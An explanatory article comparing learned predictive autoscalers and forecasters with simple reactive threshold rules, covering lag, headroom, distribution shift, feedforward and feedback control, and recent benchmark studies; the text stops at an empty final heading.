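# Simple reactive backstops and learned predictive controllers under unfamiliar conditions

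## What are learned anticipatory controllers and reactive backstops?

A *learned anticipatory controller* is a component trained on data that uses a forecast or a learned policy to respond to a changing load before measurements show that a response is needed. A *reactive backstop* is a simple fixed rule that acts only after a measured quantity crosses a limit. Cloud platforms, data networks and chemical plants use both, often together.

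Suppose a picture-sharing website runs on a group of identical servers, each able to handle at most 100 requests a second. Traffic rises in the morning and falls at night, so the operator needs a system that adds servers before the site slows down and removes them when they are idle. Cloud engineers call this *autoscaling*. Running too many servers wastes money, while running too few causes a *service violation*, a period in which latency (the wait for a reply) or errors exceed the promised limit.

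### Rules that wait for a measurement

The simplest backstop is a *threshold trigger*, which fires when one measurement, such as processor use, passes a set value. A basic one for the picture website might add one server when processor use rises above 70%, remove one when it falls below 40%, and otherwise do nothing.

Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running software across groups of machines, sizes its response to the excess. The official documentation, Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, gives this formula (for "pods", or running copies of a program, but the arithmetic is the same for servers):

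desired servers = ceiling(current servers × measured use ÷ target use)

"Ceiling" means rounding up to the next whole number. Suppose the website has 10 servers at 91% use and the operator's target is 70%. Then 10 × 91 ÷ 70 = 13, and the rule adds three servers. Ten servers at 91% are handling 910 requests a second, so 13 servers would handle 70 each. The one-at-a-time rule would also reach 13 servers, but in three rounds, with use still at about 83% after the first and 76% after the second.

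By default, Kubernetes repeats the calculation every 15 seconds and changes nothing if the ratio of measured to target use is within 0.1 of 1. At a reading of 74%, it would therefore keep the ten servers. It adds servers without deliberate delay but removes them more slowly, using the highest server count it calculated in the past five minutes. Otherwise, a brief dip in traffic would remove servers that the site needs again a moment later.

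Processor use is a less natural guide when work can wait. Suppose the website puts uploaded pictures into a queue, and servers take them out one by one for resizing. A *queue trigger* responds to how much work is waiting, or to how much buffer is left. *Scaling policy based on Amazon SQS*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives an example with 10 servers and 1,500 waiting messages. Each message takes 0.1 seconds to process and the operator will accept a delay of 10 seconds, so each server can have 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 messages waiting. Each server currently has 150, so the rule adds five servers, which reduces the backlog to 1,500 ÷ 15 = 100 each. This limit is calculated directly from the acceptable delay, whereas a 70% processor target is only indirectly related to what users experience.

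A *circuit breaker* leaves the number of servers alone. It stops calls to a failing component for a time, then tests whether the component has recovered. Say the website fetches captions from a separate database, and the database stalls. Each page request now sits waiting for an answer, holding on to memory and connections, and before long pages that need no captions at all start to fail. The remedy in Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* is a small intermediary between the website and the database, with three states named after their electrical counterparts:

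- **Closed.** Calls go through, as current flows through a closed circuit. The breaker counts recent failures, and if they exceed a threshold within a set period it opens. The count resets at intervals, so a few scattered failures do not trip it.
- **Open.** Every call fails at once, or returns a usable default such as an empty caption. A timer runs.
- **Half-open.** When the timer expires, the breaker lets a limited number of calls through. A set number of consecutive successes closes it again. A single failure reopens it and restarts the timer.

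The half-open state protects the database while it recovers, when it may be able to handle only part of its normal traffic. A sudden return to full load could make it fail again.

### Forecasts and policies

All these rules respond to something that has already risen, piled up or failed. The *lag* is the time between a change in conditions and the response taking effect, including the minutes a new server may need to start. *Headroom* is the spare capacity that absorbs a change during the lag. It costs money, because a 70% target means paying for 30% of every server to sit idle. Prediction can allow the response to start earlier. AWS's *Predictive scaling for Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling* gives the example of an application that is busy in office hours and quiet overnight, where a forecast can be used to add servers before the day's first users arrive.

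There are two quite different ways to build the learned part. One is a *learned forecast* that feeds an ordinary rule. Gao, Poghosyan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Prediction System for Proactive Autoscaling*, describe such a system at Meta, the owner of Facebook. For each service it typically takes four days of traffic in half-hour steps, 192 readings in all. It separates the daily rhythm and the trend from what remains, and fits a small linear model to the changes in that remainder. The result is an estimate of demand in the next half hour, ŷ, together with σ, the standard deviation of the model's errors on the data used to fit it. The learning stops there. The autoscaler then provides capacity for

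ŷ + α × σ

where α is a safety factor that operators can adjust. If the forecast for the picture website were 1,000 requests a second, with σ = 25 and α = 2, the autoscaler would prepare for 1,050. At 70 requests per server that makes 15 servers, when the Kubernetes formula, looking only at the present 910 requests, would ask for 13.

The alternative is a *learned policy*, which chooses the actions itself. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, trained several in a simulated cluster. Every 15 simulated seconds, the policy receives six readings: processor use, memory use, request rate, latency, error rate and the current number of servers. It then picks one of five moves, from removing two servers to adding two. The training method is *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself according to a numerical reward.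 At each step, the reward falls by 0.01 for every running server and by 1 for a service violation (before rescaling), so a step in violation lowers the reward as much as running a hundred servers for a step.

A policy that receives only present readings can still be anticipatory because of its training objective. In *Stability-Aware Proactive Autoscaling Using a Double Deep Q-Network in Cloud Computing Environments*, Kumar, Verma and Buyya (2026) define this objective as the expected sum of γ^t × r_t, where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for somewhat less. Adding a server that slightly lowers the reward now but prevents a violation some steps later therefore gives a higher total. Over many trials, training favours adding servers when the readings resemble those that came before past overloads. Their policy has the same three moves as the bare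 threshold rule (add one server, remove one, or make no change), so learning can only affect when it makes each of them.

The distinction affects how an operator can supervise the system. An operator can compare a forecast with the traffic that arrived, and AWS's *How predictive scaling works* describes predictive scaling that starts in a mode that produces forecasts without acting on them for this purpose. A policy produces only an action, such as adding a server, so the operator has to work out from the results whether the action was sensible.

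### Distribution shift

Forecasts and policies both depend on the present resembling the past. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and the conditions in which it is now used. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe a common form called *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs, p(x), changes but the relation between an input and its correct answer, p(y|x), stays the same. One of their examples is a vision model trained on daytime pictures and then used at night.

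For the picture website, the obvious case is a new traffic pattern. Somebody famous links to a picture at three in the morning, and nothing in the stored history looks like that night. Miao, Yang and Cai (2026) note in *AdaptLSTM* that product launches can redirect traffic within hours and viral posts within minutes. They tested a neural-network forecaster on public workload records from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company. When they added a sudden artificial shift to the more volatile of two sets of records, the average error of a forecaster that no longer learned nearly quadrupled, from 0.0329 to 0.1289. On the calmer set the harm was slight, and a copy that updated itself at every step had an error only 7.6% lower than the frozen one. An operator can therefore conclude little from the presence of a shift without measuring its effect on the particular service and model.

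Frequent retraining shortens the time a learned controller relies on outdated patterns but doesn't eliminate it. Meta's system refits its model for every forecast, yet Gao and colleagues report that it still needs two to three cycles, or 1 to 1.5 hours, to adapt after the traffic pattern changes, which is a long time if a viral link causes a sudden surge.

The other example is a broken sensor. Traffic is normal, but the request counter has started to miss every second request, so the model receives 455 where it should receive 910. Hodge and colleagues list faults like this among the causes of covariate shift, including a software module that uses Celsius in a system that expects Fahrenheit. Strictly, a miscounting sensor goes beyond their definition because it also changes the relation between the input and the correct answer. A reading of 455 used to require seven servers and now requires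 13. Either way, the model can be wrong even when nothing unusual is happening outside the system.

### What a fixed rule takes for granted

The Kubernetes formula has no training data for new conditions to differ from. Zhang and colleagues make this point about their own rule-based controller, which "does not train on any distribution" and computes a server count from current processor use. The Kubernetes formula gives 13 servers whether the 910 requests a second come from the usual morning crowd or from a viral link.

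This advantage is real but easy to overstate. Somebody chose the 70% threshold, probably after watching particular traffic on particular machines, and that is also a kind of fitting, with one number instead of thousands. The rule still depends on assumptions built into its threshold, sensor and lag.

A threshold can become unsuitable when the workload changes. AWS's *Enhancing auto scaling resilience by tracking worker utilization metrics* describes an image service that at first makes only thumbnails, which take half a second each. The acceptable delay is 5 seconds, so the operator sets the queue trigger at 10 waiting images per worker. Later the service also accepts large photographs that take 2 seconds each. When these make up half of the traffic, the average job takes 1.25 seconds. The trigger still holds the queue at 10 images per worker, which now take 12.5 seconds to process, two and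 a half times the acceptable delay.

A sensor can measure the wrong thing. In another case from the same AWS article, each server has ten worker threads, so it can work on ten messages at a time, and all ten threads spend most of their time waiting for a database. The server can't take on more messages, but its processor is nearly idle, so a rule based on processor use doesn't add capacity while the queue grows.

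Outright sensor failure is worse. Suppose the processor meter on the picture website begins to report half the true value. Ten servers at 91% now appear to be at 45.5%, and the formula gives 10 × 45.5 ÷ 70 = 6.5, rounded up to seven. The rule removes three servers when the site needs three more. Each of the remaining seven then receives 130 requests a second but can handle only 100. They run at full capacity, which the meter reports as 50%, so the same formula reduces the group to five, then four, then three. When readings are missing, Kubernetes assumes that the affected servers are running exactly at target before it removes any, which makes the cut smaller, but it makes no such adjustment for a wrong reading that looks plausible.

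A reactive rule works only if new servers are ready before the headroom runs out, and the formula includes no check for this.

Unfamiliar conditions can cause problems for both kinds of controller, in different ways. The viral link leaves the forecaster without a precedent, while the threshold rule only has to react quickly enough. The halved meter gives false readings to the rule and to any forecaster that uses the same meter. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one event defeats both the learned part and its backstop.

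A fair comparison of the two kinds of controller under conditions that differ from the training data needs a *calibrated baseline*, which is a simple rule tuned as an operator would tune it. Zhang and colleagues attribute some of the contradictory results in the literature to studies that compared learned policies with badly tuned rules.

An operator can also run the two together. Kumar, Verma and Buyya (2026), in *Predictive Autoscaling in Cloud-Native and Federated Cloud-Edge Computing Environments*, call this hybrid autoscaling, with forecasts for the planned part of the load and reactive triggers for surges that nobody could predict. The database company MongoDB, for example, has its predictive scaling fall back on a reactive rule when a spike is not cyclical or predictable. The *intervention rate*, the share of decisions in which the backstop overrides or supplements the learned part,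 shows roughly how much the system relies on the backstop. If nobody checks this rate, the result can be *masking*, in which the backstop keeps overall results acceptable while the learned part's errors go unnoticed. On the picture website, the forecaster could be wrong for weeks without visitors complaining, because a threshold rule adds the missing servers every morning.

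## When can a reactive rule respond in time?

A reactive rule prevents overload only if the headroom lasts until the response takes effect. Suppose load rises at a steady rate r, the lag is L and the headroom is H. The load grows by r × L before any new capacity arrives, so the service stays within its capacity only if

r × L ≤ H

The picture website's ten servers can handle 1,000 requests a second between them. If the load is 700 requests a second when the rise begins, the headroom is 300 requests a second. With a lag of 4 minutes, the fastest rise the site can absorb is 300 ÷ 4 = 75 requests a second each minute.

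If the rise continues, every later order for servers has to meet the same condition. The Kubernetes formula adds headroom in proportion to the load. At a load of 700 the target capacity is 1,000, and at 1,400 it is 2,000, so the headroom grows from 300 to 600. In a steady rise, the load grows by only r × L while each order is on its way, so a rise that the site can absorb at the start won't overwhelm it later.

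### The parts of the lag

The lag is the sum of measurement time, decision time and start-up time.

Kubernetes usually gets processor readings at intervals from an add-on called Metrics Server. In a GitHub question, *How to shorten the collecting interval(resolution) ?*, Alex quotes Metrics Server code that rejects any interval shorter than 10 seconds. Alex was concerned that even 15-second sampling would miss short peaks.

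Up to 15 seconds may then pass before Kubernetes uses a new reading in its next calculation. The tolerance around the target adds another delay. With a 70% target and a tolerance of 0.1, the rule does nothing until processor use passes 77%. If the load is rising by 50 requests a second each minute, it takes 84 seconds to go from 700 to 770 requests a second, which uses up 70 of the 300 requests a second of headroom.

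Start-up includes booting the server, loading the program and often a warm-up period. Processor use during warm-up can be misleadingly high and trigger a request for more copies of the program. By default, Kubernetes therefore ignores processor readings from a new copy during its first five minutes, unless the copy is ready for work and the whole sample was taken after it became ready.

In a 4-minute lag with 15-second intervals, measurement and decision take at most 30 seconds, ignoring the tolerance, so start-up takes at least three and a half minutes. Eliminating the measurement and decision delays would increase the fastest rise the system can absorb from 75 to about 86 a minute, while halving the start-up time would increase it to about 133.

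### When the headroom runs out

Suppose that requests the website can't handle at once will wait, and compare three surges over the 4-minute lag.

Suppose a site can handle 1,000 requests a second, its load is 700, and new servers will arrive in four minutes. If the load rises by 50 each minute, it reaches 900 by then and no requests wait. If it rises by 100 each minute, it reaches capacity after three minutes and 1,100 after four. The excess averages 50 requests a second during the last minute, which leaves 50 × 60 = 3,000 requests waiting. If the load immediately jumps to 2,100, the excess is 1,100 requests a second for all four minutes, which leaves 1,100 × 240 = 264,000 requests waiting.

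A faster rise in load produces a disproportionately larger backlog. If load rises by 200 requests per second each minute, it passes capacity after 90 seconds and exceeds it by an average of 250 requests per second for the remaining 150 seconds. This leaves a backlog of 37,500 requests, more than twelve times the backlog from a rise half as fast.

The time the queue then takes to clear depends on the surplus, which is the new capacity minus the load. The table assumes the load stays constant after the new servers arrive.

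| Load (requests a second) | Requests waiting | New total capacity | Surplus | Time to clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 3,000 | 1,200 | 100 | 30 seconds |
| 1,100 | 3,000 | 1,600 | 500 | 6 seconds |
| 2,100 | 264,000 | 2,200 | 100 | 44 minutes |
| 2,100 | 264,000 | 3,000 | 900 | 4 minutes 53 seconds |

If the load in the first row kept rising by 100 a minute, the backlog would take a minute to clear. By then the load would have reached 1,200, and a new queue would immediately start to form unless another order had arrived.

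Not every backlog is a service violation. If a service processes 1,000 requests a second, a backlog of 3,000 means a delay of about three seconds. That is too slow for somebody opening a page, but well within the 10 seconds that the operator in AWS's queue example would accept. Work that can wait gives a reactive rule more time to respond, much as a buffer tank does in a chemical plant.

The jump to 2,100 requests a second also exposes a weakness in measuring load by processor use, which can't exceed 100% however many requests are waiting. A 70% target at this load requires 30 servers, but the Kubernetes formula gives 10 × 100 ÷ 70, rounded up to 15. With 15 servers the backlog still grows by 600 requests a second. The next order brings the total to 22 servers after eight minutes, by which time 408,000 requests are waiting. The site has a large surplus of capacity only when the third order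 arrives, after twelve minutes. A trigger based on incoming requests per server would set the total to 30 at the start. By default Kubernetes can add four copies or double the total in any 15 seconds, whichever is more, so reaching 30 would take two rounds, a small delay compared with the start-up time.

### Feedforward and feedback

Process engineers dealt with the same problem long before cloud computing. In their terms, a *feedforward* controller responds to a measured or predicted disturbance, and a *feedback* controller responds to measured error in the result. *Feedforward Control under the Presence of Uncertainty* (Faanes and Skogestad, 2003) gives the example of a hot stream that flows through two tanks and mixes with cold water in the second. The goal is to keep the outlet temperature constant. A feedforward controller measures the temperature of the hot stream before the first tank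 and adjusts the cold water in advance. A feedback controller adjusts the cold water only after the outlet becomes too hot or too cold.

A forecast of website traffic is feedforward, and a threshold trigger is crude feedback. A learned policy that reads current processor use is also part of a feedback loop, because its actions change the next reading.

Feedforward depends on a model of how strongly the disturbance affects the result. Let K be the true effect, or *gain*, and K̂ the model's estimate. A disturbance of size d would change the outlet temperature by K × d. The controller applies a correction of K̂ × d in the opposite direction, which leaves

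K × d − K̂ × d = (1 − K̂/K) × K × d

The fraction left is therefore 1 − K̂/K. Suppose the hot stream would warm the outlet by 10 degrees. With K̂/K = 0.8, the controller removes 8 degrees and leaves 2, so an imperfect prediction is still very useful. An underestimate in the right direction always helps at least a little. With a ratio of 2, the controller removes 20 degrees and leaves the outlet 10 degrees too cold, which is as large an error as with no prediction. A ratio above 2 is worse than no prediction, and so is a negative ratio, which means the model has the direction wrong.

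This formula assumes that the controller knows the strength of its own correction. Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, proves a more general version in which the effects of both the disturbance and the correction may have changed. If the disturbance's effect is α_d times what the model assumes, and the correction's effect is α_u times, the fraction left is 1 − α_u/α_d. Faanes and Skogestad point out that two moderate errors can eliminate the benefit. If the correction is a third stronger than expected and the disturbance a third weaker, the ratio α_u/α_d is about 2, and the controller does no better than making no correction.

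To guard against overcorrection, engineers sometimes multiply the feedforward correction by what Skogestad calls a "chicken factor", typically 0.8. With a perfect model this leaves 20% of the disturbance for feedback to remove, but K̂/K can then reach 2.5 before prediction does harm. Meta's safety margin of α × σ instead increases the forecast. The difference makes sense because a tank can be too cold as well as too hot, whereas surplus servers cost money but don't slow the website.

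Faanes and Skogestad show that after a single step in the disturbance, a gain error leaves a lasting offset, while a delay error causes only a temporary one. For disturbances that keep rising and falling, the harm from a timing error depends on how fast they cycle. If a correction of the right size is a sixth of a cycle early or late, the remaining swing is as large as the original, and at half a cycle it is twice as large. A sixth of a cycle is four hours for daily traffic but two minutes for a surge that recurs every 12 minutes, so a forecaster that handles the daily cycle well could make rapid swings worse.

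### How feedback removes what remains

Feedback can correct an outlet temperature that is too high without identifying the cause. Most industrial loops use a *PI controller*, which adds a proportional term, based on the present error, to an integral term, which accumulates past errors. As long as any error remains, the integral term keeps changing the correction, so the loop can settle only when the error is zero.

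Skogestad compares feedforward with PI feedback on a simple simulated process. With an accurate model, the two designs give identical responses, completing 63% of a requested change in 4 seconds. He then makes the process respond 50% more strongly than the model assumes. Feedforward settles 50% above the target, while the PI controller reaches the target exactly and somewhat faster than before.

The disadvantage of feedback is that it can't start until there is an error, as the textbook chapter *Feedforward Design* explains. The first error can also be misleading. When a steam boiler has to supply more steam, the pressure in its drum falls and extra bubbles form, so the water level rises at first even though the boiler is losing water. A controller that used only the level would cut the water supply when the boiler needed more. The solution in *Feedforward Design* combines feedback from the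 level with feedforward from the difference between the steam leaving and the water entering.

### Why delay causes oscillation

Return to the 2 degrees that the imperfect prediction left in the tank. Suppose a feedback controller corrects the whole measured error once a minute. With fresh readings, the error is gone after one correction. With readings two minutes old, the error in successive minutes is

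2, 2, 2, 0, −2, −4, −4, −2, 2, 6

By the fourth value the outlet is at the right temperature, but the controller is still responding to old readings that were 2 degrees too hot. It cools the water twice more, then overcorrects in the other direction, and the swings grow. If it corrected only half of the measured error each time, the temperature would still overshoot by up to 1.5 degrees, but the swings would die out. Correcting about 15% of the error each time would almost eliminate the overshoot but slow the recovery.

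An autoscaler can make the same mistake by ordering servers again while the first batch is still starting. In the earlier example of ten servers at 91% use, the autoscaler followed the formula and ordered three more. Fifteen seconds later the original ten are just as busy, and a naive rule would order again. Kubernetes avoids this by counting servers that aren't ready as if they were at 0% use. The average across all 13 is then 10 × 91 ÷ 13 = 70%, which is the target, so the autoscaler doesn't order more.

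Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the general relationship:

φ_T = φ_0 − ω_c × T

Here φ_0 is the *phase margin* without delay, which is the extra lag, expressed as an angle, that the loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. T is the delay, φ_T is the margin that remains, and ω_c is the crossover frequency, which is higher for a more aggressive loop. The same delay therefore reduces the margin more in a fast loop than in a slow one. In Skogestad's example the margin is 1.57 radians. At the original crossover frequency of 0.25 radians a second, the loop could tolerate a delay of up to 1.57 ÷ 0.25 = 6.28 seconds. When the process becomes 50% more responsive, the frequency rises to 0.375 and the limit falls to 4.19 seconds, so a change that seems to improve the response also brings the loop closer to instability.

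Skogestad (2009), in *Feedback*, compares feedback with feedforward in another simulation. A feedback loop with a response time of 1 second copes with an added delay of 1 second, oscillates at 2 seconds and is unstable at 3, while the same delays have little effect on feedforward. He later advises making the response time at least as long as the delay. For a loop with a 4-minute delay, that means taking about eight minutes, including the delay, to complete 63% of a requested change. Skogestad stresses that the limits on feedback apply to any controller, however sophisticated. They therefore apply to a learned policy whose readings arrive late, although it may learn to make smaller corrections.

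### Which conditions favour prediction

The two halves of the analysis can be combined. Let K̂/K now be the predicted change in load divided by the actual change, and suppose the forecast comes early enough for the servers to be ready in time. The reactive rule only has to deal with what the forecast missed, so the condition becomes

(1 − K̂/K) × r × L ≤ H

For the rise of 50 a minute, prediction is unnecessary. The load would stay within the headroom even if the forecast had the wrong sign, as long as the predicted fall was no more than half the size of the actual rise. For the rise of 100 a minute, a forecast that captures a quarter of the increase is enough, because the remaining 300 requests a second just fit into the headroom. For the jump from 700 to 2,100, the forecast has to capture at least 79% of the 1,400 increase. Capturing 80% leaves 280, which fits into the headroom.

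A short lag, ample headroom and slow changes therefore favour a simple reactive rule, and they also make forecasting errors less harmful. Prediction becomes valuable when the load can outgrow the headroom within the lag, provided there is some advance sign of the change. Similarly, *Feedforward Design* notes that feedforward control of a plant has no advantage over feedback if a disturbance shows in the output at the same time as in the measurement that feedforward relies on. Sometimes even using both feedforward and feedback is not enough. Faanes and Skogestad found that both together failed to keep the temperature within its limits when they lengthened the delay in the second tank, and they concluded that the plant itself would need changes.

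Under distribution shift, the size and sign of the forecast's error matter more than the novelty of the conditions. When the link goes viral at three in the morning, a forecaster that predicts an ordinary night has a ratio of about zero, so the site depends on its lag and headroom as it would without a forecaster. A forecast of a sharp fall is more dangerous if the autoscaler acts on it, because removing servers before the surge reduces the headroom that the reactive rule needs.

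## Do learned autoscalers beat well-tuned threshold rules?

On steady traffic, recent comparisons give operators little reason to replace a well-tuned threshold rule with a learned policy. On bursty traffic, learned controllers can cause fewer service violations, but they generally run more servers to do so. The results depend heavily on which threshold rule the researchers chose for comparison.

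### Six learned policies and one rule

Zhang and colleagues call their simulated cluster and its tests RLScale-Bench. They trained six well-known algorithms, each with the same size of neural network and the same budget of 50,000 steps. They repeated each training with five random seeds, because luck in training can reverse a ranking. Each algorithm trained on one workload, a random walk between 30 and 250 requests a minute. The tests covered that workload and five others: constant, periodic, steadily rising, bursty, and "flash", a sudden tripling of traffic. Zhang and colleagues compared the algorithms with the Kubernetes formula, set to a 70% target. Each test lasted 240 steps, or one simulated hour.

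The rule was the cheapest viable controller on all six workloads. DDPG cost less only because it never ran more than one server, and it had by far the most violations. On constant, periodic and rising traffic the rule had no violations, so a learned policy could at best equal it. The differences between controllers are clearer on the other three workloads. The table omits DDPG and TD3, which often failed to learn a usable policy.

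| Controller | Cost on bursty load (rule = 100) | Violations, bursty | Violations, flash | Violations, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | 100 | 30.0 | 15.0 | 10.8 |
| DQN | 116 | 17.4 | 32.5 | 31.2 |
| PPO | 124 | 13.7 | 19.1 | 12.6 |
| SAC | 148 | 8.1 | 18.9 | 1.9 |
| A2C | 152 | 12.4 | 23.3 | 12.9 |

On bursty load, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) had less than half as many violations as the threshold rule but cost 24% more. SAC (soft actor-critic) had almost three quarters fewer violations than the rule but cost 48% more. The extra cost might be worthwhile for an operator who loses a sale with every slow page.

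Extra capacity and better information could explain the improvement more simply than proactive scaling, which Zhang and colleagues credit. The bursts are Poisson spikes, which start at random moments, so the time of one spike doesn't help predict the next. A policy can only keep more spare capacity or respond better once a spike has begun. The learned policies ran more servers on average. They also had access to the request rate, whereas the rule had only processor use, which can't rise above 100% however large the spike is.

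An operator can also give a threshold rule more headroom by lowering its target. In the simulator, the percentage of processor use is 5 + 0.7 × the requests per minute on each server, so a 70% target allows about 93 requests per minute per server and a 57% target about 74. Ignoring the rounding to whole servers, the 57% target would cost 25% more than the 70% target, or roughly as much as PPO. Zhang and colleagues tested the rule only at 70%, which is a plausible production setting, but they did not search for the best target. Their results therefore don't show whether PPO would beat a rule with the same budget.

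The benchmark also tests distribution shift less than its five new workloads suggest, because four of them stay roughly within the range of request rates used in training. Only the bursty workload clearly goes beyond it. PPO had 12.6 violations on its training workload and 13.7 on the bursty one, so the change of workload seems to have done little harm. Without a second policy trained on bursty traffic, it's hard to separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the difficulty of the load.

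### Figures that don't agree

Several published figures conflict with the text or with each other. Zhang and colleagues write that the rule trails the best learned policies on both bursty and flash traffic, but in their table the rule has 15.0 violations on flash traffic and the best learned policy has 18.9. That policy's results vary so much between seeds (standard deviation 24.6) that a tie is the safest reading.

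The paper defines the violation count as the number of steps in violation, which can't exceed 240, but the table has counts as high as 988.6. The rule's count of 10.8 on the random walk, with a standard deviation of 0.0 across five runs, is also impossible if each run counts whole steps. The paper concludes that algorithms designed for continuous actions do far worse than those designed for discrete ones, such as adding a server. That fits TD3 and DDPG, but SAC is also a continuous-action algorithm and had the fewest violations on bursty load.

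The listed costs also don't match the stated price. At $0.01 per server per step, running one server for the whole test would cost $2.40, but the table lists $0.0011 for the policy that did this.

The relative costs still look sound. Dividing the rule's cost on bursty load by the cost of one server gives 2.3 servers, in line with the averages that Zhang and colleagues report. The unit of the violation counts is unclear, and the ratios between them are usable only if it is the same for every controller. According to the preprint, the code will be released upon publication, which should allow others to check.

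### When the comparison rule collapses

Reinforcement learning has made little headway in production autoscaling and scheduling. The usual explanation is that late readings and changing workloads hurt learned controllers more than simple ones. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, tested this explanation on three influential systems: DeepRM, which allocates computing resources to waiting jobs; Decima, which schedules data-processing jobs with several dependent stages; and an autoscaler by Rossi and colleagues that learns as it runs.

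For each system they considered three disturbances: late readings, a workload with more very large jobs, and small deliberate distortions of the policy's inputs. They predicted that the learned controller would degrade more than the simple one in all nine cases. They pre-registered these predictions, fixing them and the statistical tests before running the disturbed experiments. Seven of the nine predictions were false.

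The count of true predictions is weak evidence in favor of learned controllers, because Khilji and colleagues scored a prediction as true only if the learned controller ended up behind its rival. DeepRM's lead in average job slowdown shrank slightly under distorted inputs, from 24.5 to 23.6, but the prediction counted as false because DeepRM remained ahead. The two predictions that came true both concerned the Rossi autoscaler, which was already behind before any disturbance.

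The larger problem was with the controllers used for comparison. With readings 10 seconds old, the Rossi autoscaler beat the threshold rule supplied with its simulator by 965 cost units, a large margin given that the autoscaler's total cost in undisturbed conditions was about 204. The supplied rule reacted to every stale reading and oscillated between the minimum and maximum number of servers, and load at times reached about three times capacity.

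Khilji and colleagues then substituted a rule equivalent to the one in Kubernetes, with the same 10% tolerance around the target (a *deadband*) and five-minute delay before removing servers. Positive numbers in the table mean the learned autoscaler was cheaper.

| Condition | Lead over the supplied rule | Lead over the production-grade rule |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | −85.8 | −31.6 |
| Readings 10 seconds late | +965.1 | +23.0 |
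| More very large jobs | −106.0 | −52.4 |
| Distorted inputs | −91.0 | −36.8 |

The learned autoscaler's lead with late readings fell from 965 to 23, and the production-grade rule won the other three comparisons. This smaller lead depends on the rule's settings. Khilji and colleagues tried eight combinations of target and removal delay, and with late readings the learned autoscaler stayed ahead in only three, all with a cautious target of 40% or 50%. At targets of 60% and above, the rule did better even with late readings.

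The table also shows that a baseline can be weak in one condition and strong in another. In each of the three conditions without lag, the supplied rule cost about 54 units less than the production-grade rule, which adds to the cost by waiting five minutes before removing servers. Researchers who tested only with fresh readings would have had no reason to suspect that the supplied rule was a weak baseline under lag.

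The learned autoscaler changed its configuration about 1,500 times in each undisturbed test window, against 56 for the supplied threshold rule, but the published cost formula gives such changes a weight of only 1%. Under lag, the learned autoscaler beat the supplied rule only when it continued learning. A copy with learning switched off lost to the same rule by 234 units.

DeepRM's success under lag has a similar weakness. Its rival's delayed instructions were often impossible to carry out by the time they arrived, and the test then made the rival do nothing. This happened in 68.6% of the disturbed steps. When Khilji and colleagues let the rival substitute a sensible action, DeepRM stayed ahead, but its lead shrank by 63%.

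### The case for Decima

The study's best evidence for learned controllers comes from Decima. Khilji and colleagues compared it with a scheduler that respects the order of a job's stages and favours the job with the least work remaining. They considered this scheduler stronger than the one in the original comparison. Decima performed better in all four conditions, undisturbed and disturbed.

With more very large jobs in the workload, however, Decima's lead over the new, supposedly stronger scheduler was about fifty times its lead over the original one, which divides the machines into fixed shares. Its lead over the new scheduler was also larger under the other two disturbances. If the runs are comparable, the new scheduler did worse than the old one, so beating it is weaker evidence for Decima than it seems.

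Decima's original developers reported a 21% improvement over tuned heuristics on a real cluster. The released code can't reproduce that comparison. Khilji and colleagues measured a 3.0% improvement over the strongest rival included in the code. Fixed shares significantly outperformed Decima at one mild level of lag, but Decima led by wide margins at higher levels.

Even so, learning could plausibly help with scheduling. A scheduler has to choose among many jobs whose stages depend on each other, and no single measurement gives an operator something to set a threshold on. An autoscaler for one service makes a much simpler decision, and processor use or queue length already provides most of the information it needs.

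### How common are weak baselines?

According to the review *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), researchers compare nearly every proactive autoscaler with the default Kubernetes rule. Some use an even simpler rule. For example, Kumar and colleagues compared their learned policy with one that adds or removes one server at a time.

A single setting can decide such a comparison. In *ScaleBench*, Wang, Alam and Ullah (2026) ran an online shop made of ten small services on a real two-machine cluster, with 36 minutes of traffic modelled on Wikipedia's. With the Kubernetes rule, 1.00% of requests exceeded the half-second limit at a 50% target and 4.71% at an 80% target. With a research autoscaler called DAS, 4.50% did. DAS therefore looks slightly better than the rule or more than four times worse, depending on which target its designers choose for the comparison.

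The same test included PBScaler, which uses a trained model to predict whether a given allocation of servers would cause violations. Under PBScaler, 29.50% of requests exceeded the limit, even though it ran many servers. PBScaler starts its search only after a violation, so this is a failure of its learned decisions rather than of acting early. The test also covered only one application and one short workload, and Wang and colleagues had to adapt the published code to their platform.

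### A rule tuned by search

Liu, Farkiani and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison in *BACC*, using five traffic records from Microsoft's cloud. They tuned the Kubernetes rule on two days of data by trying every target from 20% to 100% in steps of five points, with three removal delays. For each service goal, they kept the cheapest setting that met the goal on all five records. They then tested the chosen settings in simulation on the next two days. Two ways of measuring violations and two levels of strictness gave 20 cases across the five records.

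In tests by Liu and colleagues, the tuned threshold rule met its goal in 16 of 20 cases. Scaling directly from a forecast succeeded in 10, and OptScaler, an existing predictive method, in 12. Their own system, BACC, succeeded in all 20. BACC combines a forecast with feedback. It adjusts its safety margin according to how many violations have already occurred, and it can add servers early when load exceeds the plan. When Liu and colleagues doubled the start-up time without giving the controllers the new value, the rule still succeeded in 16 cases and BACC in 20, while OptScaler fell to 10.

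All four of the rule's failures were on the burstiest record, and one shows how a fixed rule can fail under distribution shift. With a 55% target, the rule kept violations within the permitted 5% during the two tuning days, but they rose to 9.96% over the next two days.

A more cautious threshold would have been enough to handle the bursty load. Liu and colleagues had also run the rule with a 30% target, for a stricter goal, and on the same bursty record it had 3.10% violations with an average of 7.4 servers, compared with 3.95% and 6.8 for BACC. Part of BACC's advantage on bursty load is therefore that it found a suitable margin by itself, whereas an operator would have had to know in advance that 55% was too high. The remaining difference is that the rule with the 30% target used about 9% more servers.

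On the four steadier records, both controllers met the goals, and BACC used between 10.7% and 55.5% fewer servers. Part of this saving comes from the test design, which used one threshold for all five records. As a result, the rule ran the easy ones with far fewer violations than the goal allowed. An operator who tuned the threshold for each service would recover some of the difference.

### Forecasts that repeat the last value

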